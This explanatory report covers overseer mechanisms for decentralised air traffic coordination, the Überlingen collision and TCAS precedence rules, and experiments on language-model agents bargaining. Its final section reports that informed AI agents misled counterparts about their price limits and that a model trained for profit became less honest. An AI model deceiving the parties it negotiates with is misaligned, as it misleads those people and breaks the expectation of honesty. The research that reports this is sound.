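| Plan | Cost to centre 1 | Cost to centre 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| M | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Each centre has 10 credits and values each credit at 0.1. In round 1, centre 1 proposes A and centre 2 proposes B. Neither proposes M, the system optimum. TACo selects B, for which centre 2 would have to pay about 40 credits. Centre 2 has only 10, so the round fails and its weight rises from 0 to 1.

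In round 2, centre 1 counts both centres' costs equally and proposes M, while centre 2 still proposes B. TACo now selects M, and centre 1 pays 5 credits, which it can afford. The total cost is 4 instead of 8. No payment could have led to M in round 1, because M was not on the list. The overseer improves the result mainly by changing what the centres propose.

The weights also affect the bidding. The proofs by Im and colleagues assume that the centres bid according to their blended costs, and the example makes the same assumption.

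### A tax that nobody collects

The overseer also sets a *tax parameter*, κ, which fixes the value of a credit to centre i:

bᵢ = 1 / (κRᵢ)

Im and colleagues borrow this formula from automated exchanges for digital assets, where the price of an asset falls as the exchange's stock of it grows. They call the intervention "taxation-like", although the overseer collects nothing. A higher κ makes every credit worth less, so a centre needs more credits to win over the others.

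Each centre values its whole reserve at 1/κ, the value of a credit multiplied by the size of the reserve. This value is the same however many credits the centre has, so κ limits what any centre can pay. In the example κ is 1, so each reserve is worth 1, but the 40 credits that centre 2 promised were worth 4. If κ were 0.1, a credit would be worth 1, and centre 2 could win the same agreement with about 4 credits. The centres would then settle on B in round 1, at twice the lowest possible cost.

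A low κ ends the talks quickly, while a high κ prolongs them and allows more time for the weights to improve the proposals. But the overseer starts another round only if somebody cannot pay, so the process ends once everyone can afford the plan, even if it is inefficient.

*Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* describes the authority as adjusting κ in response to shortfalls, but in the algorithm, κ stays fixed during a negotiation and only the weights change.

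Reserves also affect which plan wins. TACo selects the listed option with the lowest weighted cost, apart from the effect of the trading unit. With these credit values and blended costs, that is the plan with the lowest

Σₖ (ρₖ + wₖ) Jₖ(o)

where ρₖ is centre k's share of all the credits. In round 1 the weights are zero, so a centre with 20 credits counts 20 times as much as a centre with 1. The shares always add up to 1, while the weights add up to r − 1, so the weights matter more as the rounds go on. They tend to favour the other side: Im and colleagues note that centres with large reserves have smaller shortfalls and so gain less weight. Nothing in the rules makes the two effects cancel out.

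### How many rounds it can take

Let B be the most that the choice of plan can change any one centre's cost. Im and colleagues state that the process ends within κB rounds, rounded up. They argue that in round r, any two proposed plans differ by at most B/r in blended cost. A centre never pays more than this difference, so by round κB it never has to pay more than 1/κ, the value of its reserve.

The proof that the difference shrinks to B/r contains an error. The proof splits the difference in blended cost into the centre's own part, which is at most B, and the weighted part, which it bounds by rB. Dividing their sum by r gives B/r + B, but the proof continues with only B/r.

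The claim itself can also fail. Suppose the first plan costs 0 for centre 1 and 9 for centre 2, the second costs 10 and 0, and all the weight is on centre 2 after one failed round. Centre 1's blended costs are 4.5 for the first plan and 5 for the second, so it proposes the first. Centre 2's are 9 and 0, so it proposes the second. The proposals differ by 9 in centre 2's blended cost, which exceeds the claimed limit of 10/2 = 5.

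A weaker version holds if each centre finds its best plan exactly. Suppose one centre proposes plan a and another proposes plan b. The weighted part of the cost can be at most B lower for b than for a, because otherwise the first centre would have proposed b. By the same reasoning applied to the second centre, it can be at most B higher. Any centre's own cost also differs by at most B between the plans, so its blended cost differs by at most 2B/r.

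This also limits the payments, because TACo leaves each agent at least about as well off as it would be under an average option on the list. The process therefore ends within about 2κB rounds if the trading unit is small compared with the reserves. An overseer that needs agreement within a fixed number of rounds should use half the κ that Im and colleagues recommend. It also has to know B, which depends on the centres' costs.

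Finding the exact best plan is difficult in practice. With 30 flights and five routes each, there are 5³⁰ (about 9 × 10²⁰) possible plans. Im and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good plans but may miss the best one. Every simulated negotiation ended, but the corrected proof does not strictly cover these negotiations.

### How far the result can be from the optimum

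The joint objective is the sum of the centres' costs. For n centres, Im and colleagues prove that the optimality gap in round r is at most

nB(δ + 1/r), where δ = Σₖ |wₖ/r − 1/n|

δ measures how far the weights are from an even split. This result does not depend on the faulty inequality, but it requires the centre that proposed the winning plan to have found its best plan exactly.

No plan can miss the optimum by more than nB, because no centre's cost can vary by more than B. The overseer therefore learns something new from the bound only if δ + 1/r is below 1. In round 1, when all the weights are zero, δ is 1 and the bound is 2nB, twice the largest possible gap. The table gives the bound in round 10 for three centres, for which the largest possible gap is 3B.

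| How the weights are split | δ + 1/r | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all three centres | 0.20 | 0.6B |
| Equally between two centres | 0.67 | 2B |
| All on one centre | 1.33 | 4B |

Further rounds lower the bound only if all three centres share the weight. The other two figures stay the same however long the negotiation lasts. The overseer gives weight to whichever centres overspend, and Im and colleagues do not prove that the weight evens out over time. They note that unequal reserves can make the imbalance worse.

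The paper replaces δ with its largest possible value, 2(1 − 1/n), to give overseers a formula for choosing κ that doesn't include δ. This formula applies only to target gaps above 2(n − 1)B. For three centres, that threshold is 4B, but no gap can exceed 3B. For two centres, it is 2B, which is the largest possible gap. Any outcome therefore meets every target the formula covers, whatever κ is.

A high κ does not guarantee many rounds either, because the centres may be able to afford their first agreement. Im and colleagues recommend enforcing a minimum number of rounds when the overseer needs a guaranteed gap, but this works only if the weights are close to even.

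If the centres will adopt any weights they receive, the overseer could broadcast equal ones at the start. With a weight of c for every centre, any plan a centre proposes is within B/c of the optimum, because a selfish plan saves the centre at most B, while each unit of extra total cost counts against the plan c times. In the example with plans A, B and M, weights of 1 lead both centres to propose M immediately, and no credits need to be transferred.

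The advantage of starting at zero is that the overseer intervenes only when the centres cannot agree using the credits they have. Im and colleagues describe this gradual guidance as a way to preserve the centres' autonomy. But it also lets the centres settle on a poor plan early.

### The programme behind the case study

The test case adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *collaborative trajectory options program* (CTOP), which manages traffic through congested or stormy airspace. The FAA's *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014) explains that an airline can list several routes for a flight and rate each one in minutes of ground delay. It gives the example of a flight from Denver to Washington with seven options, rated from 0 for the preferred route to 120. A rating of 25 means that the airline would rather wait up to 25 minutes for its preferred route than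 take the route with that rating.

The FAA's Command Center runs the programme. For each flight, software adds the expected delay on each route to that route's rating and assigns the route with the lowest sum. Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the Command Center creates and revises the programme, while the en route centres help to identify the problem area, monitor the results and request changes. The Command Center is therefore an arbiter, although it consults the centres and takes account of the airlines' preferences.

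Estes and Ball (2019), in *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*, report that the programme had received only limited use. They also show that giving each flight the best route available to it can produce a poor result overall. Suppose a storm halves the capacity of an area, and every flight has a detour that is as bad for it as waiting 20 minutes on the ground. A queue builds up until the delay reaches 20 minutes. From then on, half the flights wait 20 minutes and the other half take the detour, so every flight loses the equivalent of 20 minutes.

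If every second flight had taken the detour from the start, the rest could have flown without delay, and the average loss would have been 10 minutes. A flight that takes the detour shortens the queue for the flights behind it, but the programme does not count this benefit when it assigns routes.

Airlines can also gain by leaving routes off their lists. If an airline lists a detour for a flight, the programme may reroute that flight and move other airlines' flights up into its slot. If the airline leaves the detour out, the flight keeps its slot, and the airline can then give that slot to one of its later flights and reroute the first flight itself. The FAA circular states that submitting a list never puts an airline at a disadvantage, which is wrong in cases like this.

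Estes and Ball tested the rules on four hours of real traffic with randomly generated costs for the detours. The table gives the average cost per flight, in equivalent minutes of ground delay, before and after the airlines rearranged their own flights.

| Method | Before, full lists | After, full lists | Before, routes withheld | After, routes withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing programme | 27.4 | 23.4 | 44.1 | 22.5 |
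| Revised rules | 21.0 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 19.7 |

Under the revised rules, the airline that vacates a slot is offered it first, and the benefit of a reroute to that airline's other flights is taken into account. The lowest possible average was 15.4 minutes. Withholding routes made the existing programme's first assignment much worse, but the airlines made up for this when they rearranged their flights. Withholding therefore did harm mainly by making the programme's own schedule a poor guide to what the airlines would do.

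### Three centres and 30 flights

In Im and colleagues' version, the airlines still supply the routes, but the centres choose among them. Each centre proposes a complete plan, with one route for every flight, and tries to keep its own airspace simple to manage. It judges plans by traffic complexity, which is calculated from a matrix of how the traffic in its airspace varies.

The simulation covered the Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta centres and 30 flights that crossed all three. In each of 10,000 runs, the centres received random reserves of 1 to 20 credits, and κ took a random value between 0.1 and 100. The flights and their routes stayed the same throughout, so the runs show how reserves and κ affected one traffic situation, but not how well the method handles different ones.

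When credits had a high value, 98.44% of the runs ended in the first round. When they had a low value, negotiations usually lasted longer, and the final plan had a lower total cost than the first-round agreement in 90.28% of runs. It also spread the cost more evenly, as measured by the Gini index, in 79.08% of runs. A few runs ended with a worse plan than the first-round one. These comparisons do not measure closeness to the optimum, since the centres' first-round proposals are entirely selfish.

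Im and colleagues also compared the framework with three other methods:

- A central optimiser searched for the plan with the lowest total cost.
- A first-come-first-served coordinator assigned the best available route to each flight in order of departure.
- In a majority vote, the centres chose among their selfish proposals, with ties broken at random.

With a high κ, the framework came close to the central optimiser on both cost and fairness. It sometimes found a slightly lower-cost plan, because the genetic algorithm also involves chance and the "optimum" in the comparison is only an estimate. The first-come, first-served method had about the same cost as the framework with a low κ. Voting did worse, and its results varied widely.

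The vote is a weak comparison for this purpose. Each of the three centres would presumably vote for its own proposal, producing a three-way tie that is broken at random. The voters also never saw the better plans that centres propose in later rounds.

Every run stayed within the theoretical limits on rounds and on the optimality gap, but many runs could not have exceeded the gap limit. A run that ended in round 1 had a gap limit of 6B, and its gap could not have been larger than 3B.

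### What the centres would have to accept

The framework relies on the centres to adopt the overseer's weights, even though it models them as self-interested. Suppose that M in the earlier example cost each centre 3, for a total of 6. Round 1 would go as before, and centre 2 would again receive a weight of 1. In round 2, centre 1 would propose M and centre 2 would propose B, but TACo would now select B, which costs 8 in total, because centre 2's costs would count three times as much as centre 1's.

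Centre 2 would get its favourite plan for about 5 credits instead of 40. Centre 1 would be about 4 better off with M, measured by its own costs and the promises made in the auction. It accepts B only because its blended cost counts centre 2's savings as its own. A centre that kept using its own costs would not accept so little, and the limits on payments and rounds would no longer apply.

The rule for updating the weights also gives centres a reason to overbid. If a centre promises more credits than it has, all the centres give more weight to its costs in the next round, and it keeps its reserve and its place in the talks. An agent that plans ahead could exploit this, and the convergence proofs do not cover such agents.

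A centre also cannot compare the deal with having no agreement, because somebody has to route the flights. The framework specifies no outcome for negotiations that end without agreement, so a failed round leads only to another round with new weights. If centres could fall back on the Command Center's assignment, each could judge whether the negotiated plan was better for it than the existing system.

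The centres also have to share more information than TACo requires. To calculate its blended cost, a centre must know what each plan costs the centres that have received weight. This may be feasible for traffic complexity, since a centre could estimate its neighbours' costs from the flight routes, but it would be harder for agents with commercial secrets. Im and colleagues say that the framework keeps the value each centre puts on credits private, but the overseer can use the formula to calculate that value from κ and the centre's reserve, both of which it knows.

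Traffic complexity differs from collision risk. A plan with low total complexity could leave one centre with a dangerous concentration of aircraft, so the centres would also need a safety limit. Im and colleagues let centres rule out plans that break their local constraints, but their simulation compares cost and fairness, not how often aircraft come too close. The simulation also does not settle whose instruction applies when two authorities disagree, as a controller and an automatic system did before the Überlingen collision of 2002.

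### Other ways to oversee the centres

Related work by the same group uses simpler forms of oversight. *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* describes a model in which overloaded sectors take turns to shift flights' departure times. Each sector minimises

Lᵢ + κ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Lⱼ

where Lᵢ is its own overload. Here κ is not a tax but the weight that a sector gives to every other sector's overload, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as its own. Under mild conditions, the sectors reach an equilibrium after a finite number of changes.

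In simulations with 24 hours of European flight data, even a very small κ greatly reduced the total overload. This supports broadcasting small, equal weights from the start, although the sectors still have to adopt them. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) instead examines rules that directly restrict the changes a sector may make on its own. Such rules do not require a sector to care about its neighbours, but somebody has to check that the sectors follow them.

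*Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* summarises two 2026 papers in which a coordinator sends recommendations that each agent can ignore. The coordinator chooses them so that following them is in each agent's interest with at least a set probability, even if the coordinator has misjudged the agent's costs. Raising that probability makes agents less likely to deviate but leaves fewer plans to recommend. In tests on airlines sharing a departure queue, the method reduced delays compared with first come, first served.

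The FAA still relies on central planning. Its *Section 6. Trajectory‐Based Operations (TBO)* still lists CTOP among the traffic management tools, and the FAA says Command Center managers are due to get new software for adjusting schedules and routes. The agency is also introducing an AI-assisted tool called SMART, which predicts where demand will exceed capacity and helps planners find flights to reroute.

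The tool began limited operation around Washington in September 2026, and in November the FAA announced its extension to all 22 US en route centres (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). Specialists in Washington send recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to the relevant facilities. Local managers decide whether to act on them, so the central party is closer to a mediator than an arbiter, although the managers do not negotiate with each other.

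The FAA says that the tool helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures don't measure the effect on other traffic or on the centres that received the rerouted flights. More than two dozen members of Congress had called for a pause and asked how the FAA had tested the system for safety and trained its staff. Pope notes that the November announcement did not answer their questions.

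## The Überlingen collision, where a controller and an automatic system disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, 69 of them in the Tupolev. An automatic system on the two aircraft had determined that the Tupolev should climb and the Boeing should descend. But an air traffic controller had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed that instruction.

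The accident shows that a central authority does not always make decentralised coordination safer. The controller was the central authority here, since crews normally have to obey a controller's instructions. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, either the controller or the automatic system would have prevented the collision if the other had not intervened.

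### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without ground equipment. The unit on each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The unit then calculates the time until each aircraft is closest by dividing its distance by the closing speed.

At cruising altitude, the unit issues a *traffic advisory* about 48 seconds before that point, so that the pilots start looking for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, usually an instruction to climb or descend. The jets at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots and received their resolution advisories when they were 7.1 nautical miles apart, which left 36 seconds.

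The two aircraft must not both climb or both descend. A booklet from the FAA explains how the units of TCAS II, the version on airliners, avoid this:

- Each unit predicts what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended, and picks the direction that gives more vertical distance. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough distance without doing so.
- It sends its choice to the other unit as a restriction. If it has chosen to climb, the other unit may only choose to descend.
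- A unit that receives a restriction before it has chosen normally takes the opposite direction.
- If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher *Mode S address*, a fixed number that identifies its transponder, switches.

This is much simpler than choosing an arrival order. Only two joint outcomes are acceptable, and both units have the same aim, so they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to misstate anything. They only need to pick the same outcome, and any tie-breaking rule will work if both apply it.

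At Überlingen, the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it was to descend and the Tupolev was to climb. If both units had chosen the same direction, the Boeing's unit would have had to switch because it had the higher address.

The units can only advise, and the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre. TCAS is designed for pilots to start within five seconds. It also depends on the other aircraft having a working transponder that reports the right altitude. Safety studies cited by the FAA found that TCAS causes some near-collisions but reduces the total by more than 90%.

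### The last fifty seconds

The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft, which are 9.9 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | The message ends and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. At the same moment, TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
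| 21:35:03 | The controller has had no reply and repeats the instruction. The Tupolev crew acknowledge it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS throughout. In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the advisory to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot spoke up again when TCAS advised a faster climb, but the crew kept descending.

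The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky. In the dark, neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's altitude by eye until it was too late.

The BFU's findings cover three combinations:

| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, as TCAS advises | Descends, as TCAS advises | Safe separation |
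| Descends, as the controller instructs | Stays level, with no TCAS advice | No collision |
| Descends, as the controller instructs | Descends, as TCAS advises | Collision |

The BFU believes the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. His instruction came seven seconds before the TCAS advisory.

### One controller and disabled equipment

The disagreement arose only because the controller noticed the conflict so late. To keep the aircraft properly separated, he needed to give the instruction by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did. TCAS would then not have needed to intervene.

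Two controllers were on duty that night at the Zurich centre, which also controlled this part of German airspace. One had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other had to cover two workstations, which had different radio frequencies and showed traffic at different scales. Besides the two jets, he had to guide a delayed Airbus to Friedrichshafen airport.

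Technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors at the time, and several safeguards were missing or failed:

- The radar was in a fallback mode without its visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know that the alert was off.
- An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room noticed it.
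- The technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen, which distracted him from the two jets.
- Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, without success.

Three more colleagues were in the room, one of them to support the controller, but he did not know their tasks. The Tupolev crew had studied TCAS in theory but had never practised with it in a simulator.

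The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed unclear international rules on TCAS, and faulted the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, for leaving workstations unstaffed at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management. Clear rules of precedence would probably have prevented the collision, as would a second controller or a working alert.

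### What the rules said about precedence

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, had published several texts on TCAS by 2002. Its rules of the air allowed pilots to depart from right-of-way rules to follow an advisory, but did not clearly require it. Its operating procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Its warning never to manoeuvre against an advisory was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications.

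The guidance for pilots was no clearer. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first, but it also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with their clearance. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. A leaflet from European regulators clearly told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but it did not legally bind the operators, which were based in Russia and Bahrain.

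Controllers were not to interfere with an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported following an advisory. This rule could not help at Überlingen, because the controller never heard the Boeing crew's report and the Tupolev crew were not following their advisory.

The danger was already known because two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001, after a controller mixed up the two flights. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended as the controller instructed.

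### How the rule and the software changed

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories, whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after them. ICAO revised its operating procedures in 2003. Pilots must now respond to an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, says that crews trained in the United States had always put TCAS first.

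The software changed as well. The units at Überlingen could reverse their advisories during an encounter, but only under strict conditions meant to prevent frequent switching. One condition was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two jets descended almost level with each other and never met the conditions.

Engineers had developed a modification to TCAS for such cases before the accident. When Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter with this change, TCAS reversed its advisories. The aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had followed the new advice.

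Version 7.1 of TCAS II, whose standard dates from 2008, added reversal logic for two aircraft climbing or descending together. This gives a crew that follows the rule some protection from one that does not. It also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

### When a second authority helps

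A rule that put the controller first would not have worked, so the choice of rule matters here in a way it does not for the transponder addresses. Every aircraft under air traffic control has an assigned altitude. If that counts as an instruction, crews could never leave it on the advice of TCAS, and the system would be almost useless. If only new instructions count, the Tupolev crew would obey the controller and the Boeing crew, who had no new instruction, would follow TCAS, which leads to the same collision.

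The rule also has to specify when authority passes from the controller to TCAS and back. TCAS takes precedence from the resolution advisory until it announces "clear of conflict". A traffic advisory alone does not entitle pilots to manoeuvre, so the Tupolev crew were right to start descending when the controller told them to. Seven seconds later they should have reversed the descent they had just begun. This is hard under stress without practice, so the BFU also recommended simulator training.

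TCAS is preferable in the last half-minute mainly because it has better information. Its units exchange data every second and advise both aircraft, whereas the controller in Zurich instructed only one and had a radar picture that refreshed every 12 seconds. The first image to show clearly that the Boeing was descending appeared eight seconds before the collision, which may have been too late for even a controller watching the screen to help.

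The controller could have learned of the advisories sooner if the aircraft had sent them to the ground automatically. The equipment could do this, but air traffic control was not yet using the function. In 2004 the BFU recommended that ICAO develop such a link. Under current FAA rules, controllers must not contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it. Because a report can arrive late or not at all, the pilots' duty to follow TCAS cannot depend on whether the controller knows about the advisory.

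Controllers are still necessary because TCAS covers only the final seconds before a possible collision, and they normally keep aircraft far enough apart that it isn't needed. A central authority that plans further ahead, such as the overseer Im and colleagues propose for traffic flow, would conflict with TCAS only if crews still felt they had to follow the authority's plan after a TCAS advisory.

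According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, TCAS is not fully compatible with some air traffic control procedures and airspace designs, and version 7.1 does not change this.

### ACAS X

The FAA has also sponsored a successor to TCAS II, called ACAS X. TCAS II selects advisories largely by rules and thresholds that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, a computer calculates in advance the expected penalty for each possible advisory in a very large number of situations, which differ in the aircraft's relative altitude, vertical speeds and time left before a potential collision. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and low for an alert or a reversal. In flight, the unit looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty, allowing for uncertainty in its measurements.

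The designers still have to set those penalties. A higher penalty for alerts gives pilots fewer unnecessary alarms but delays some necessary ones.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues the same kinds of advisories as TCAS II and can coordinate with it, so pilots do not need a new rule of precedence. Other versions are intended for drones, and the one for larger drones can also advise turns.

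Standards bodies published the requirements for ACAS Xa in 2018, but in slides for a 2024 ICAO meeting, the FAA still described TCAS II as mandatory in US airspace for civilian turbine-engined aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers. Aircraft that adopt ACAS X will therefore have to coordinate with many that still use TCAS II.

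## Language-model agents bargaining in experiments

Language models bargain in ordinary language, without a fixed strategy, and they can bluff. In controlled experiments, researchers set how much each agent values each outcome, so they can calculate the best possible deal and compare it with the one the agents reach. A shortfall does not always mean the models bargained badly, because when both sides keep their values private, even perfect bargainers will sometimes miss a deal that would have helped both.

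### The cost of private information

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a seller with one item and one possible buyer. Their theorem assumes that each side knows only its own value for the item, that the two values are independent, and that each could lie anywhere within a known range. It also assumes that the ranges overlap, so neither side can always be sure a sale is worthwhile, and that both sides care only about their expected gain in money.

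Under these conditions, no protocol can meet all three of the following requirements when both sides act in their own interest:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as it would with no deal.
- Nobody outside the deal has to contribute money.

Buyers can gain by understating how much they value an item, and sellers by overstating it. Rules can remove this incentive by charging the buyer only the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's full stated value, because neither side's claim then affects its own price. But if the item is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.8. A third party has to supply the missing 0.4, which equals the whole gain from the sale.

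Now suppose that both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that nobody supplies a subsidy. In a simple protocol, both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. They trade only if

2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4.

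A buyer with value 0.6 therefore bids 0.48, a seller with value 0.4 asks 0.52, and they miss a gain of 0.2.

To find the average loss, let d be the gain v − c, which has probability density 1 − d for gains between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The agents trade only when d is at least 1/4, so their average gain is the integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gains. They miss 7 out of every 16 worthwhile trades, but those trades have the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other protocol does better on average in this case.

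A mediator cannot get around the limit, because the theorem covers every protocol that lets the agents refuse to take part. An overseer could get around it by paying a subsidy. An arbiter that can make both agents take part needs no subsidy, because some rules would then produce every worthwhile trade, although some agents would expect to lose by participating.

The theorem does not apply if both sides already know that a sale is worthwhile. If the seller's value is never above $2.10 and the buyer's is never below it, a fixed price of $2.10 always suits both. The agents in several of the experiments below were in this position or close to it, so private information does not explain a failure to trade.

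For some problems, rules exist that make honesty each agent's best policy, but language models do not necessarily behave as theory predicts. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two models in 30 auctions each, in which an agent never gains by misstating its value. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of its auctions, but its bids were close enough that the item still always went to the agent that valued it most.

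### Delay in supply contracts

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate contracts between a manufacturer and a retailer. Each unit costs the manufacturer 30 to make, and the retailer resells it for 60. The contract sets a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, and the manufacturer considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds.

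The payment only divides the profit, so the joint total depends on the quantity. At these prices, the best order equals average demand, with an expected joint profit of about 2,160 if demand is high and 960 if it is low. A buyer with high demand may pretend that demand is low to get a better price. If the agents then settle on 40 units, the joint profit is about 1,200.

In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the best possible profit, so they mostly got the quantity right. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational agents would have needed 1.25. Each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10% to 60%, depending on the agent and the condition, and the agents' prompts included this rule. After this reduction, the agents kept 66.2% of the best possible profit, compared with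 96.4% for rational agents.

This loss depends heavily on how much value each round of delay removes. Even at the mildest setting, a 10% loss of value per round for both sides, the agents kept 74.7%. But a round between language models takes seconds, so few companies would lose a tenth of a contract's value per round unless a person had to approve every offer. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test.

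The strongest model from each company captured 98.9% of the profit on average, compared with 91.0% for the weakest, but took 3.25 rounds instead of 2.75. When delay was penalized, the difference in profit almost disappeared (65.3% and 65.4%). Stronger models seem to find good contracts by making and rejecting more proposals, which is sensible when delay carries little penalty.

Stronger models were also much better at avoiding harmful deals. Agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, but the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models have a program check the profit before an agent can accept a contract.

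The choice of model also affected how buyers and sellers split the profit. When both sides used the same model, buyers received 40% of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Capability did not explain these differences, since Alibaba's strongest model did worse as a seller than the strongest models from the other two companies.

Natural language makes such experiments harder to score. Liang and Xu used another model to extract the final terms from each conversation, and later found four contracts in which an agent had given a price per unit instead of the total payment. In a Yale study, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by having models submit binding offers separately from their messages. Their tournament pitted five leading models against each other in 15,000 negotiations over a price.

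A tournament mainly shows which agents do well for themselves. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that warm agents tended to do better in an AI tournament. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end in deadlock, so an aggressive style can leave both sides with none of the gains from a deal.

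### When agents know each other's limits

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether it is an advantage to know the worst price the other side would accept. They used five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The agents bargained over groceries and household basics. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00. Both sides named a price in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask.

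In an experiment with five language models, a buyer and a seller could always reach a deal that benefited both, and they did so in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition. Any deal realised the full joint gain, so almost none of it was lost. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side got the smaller share with all five models, whereas standard theory predicts that it will take most of the gain. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an uninformed buyer took 70% of the gain and an uninformed seller took 68%.

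The opening offers suggest that not knowing the other side's limit made it easier to hold out. Uninformed agents relied on the range they had been given, and in about two-thirds of trials they opened with a price the other side could not accept. Informed agents opened closer to the middle and then conceded more. An uninformed buyer might start at $1.40 when the seller needs at least $1.90, which keeps the midpoint of later offers low.

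Informed agents also misled the other side about their own limits, but gained little from it. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, gave them average scores of 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, the pair became more aggressive and achieved a lower total gain than the untrained agents.

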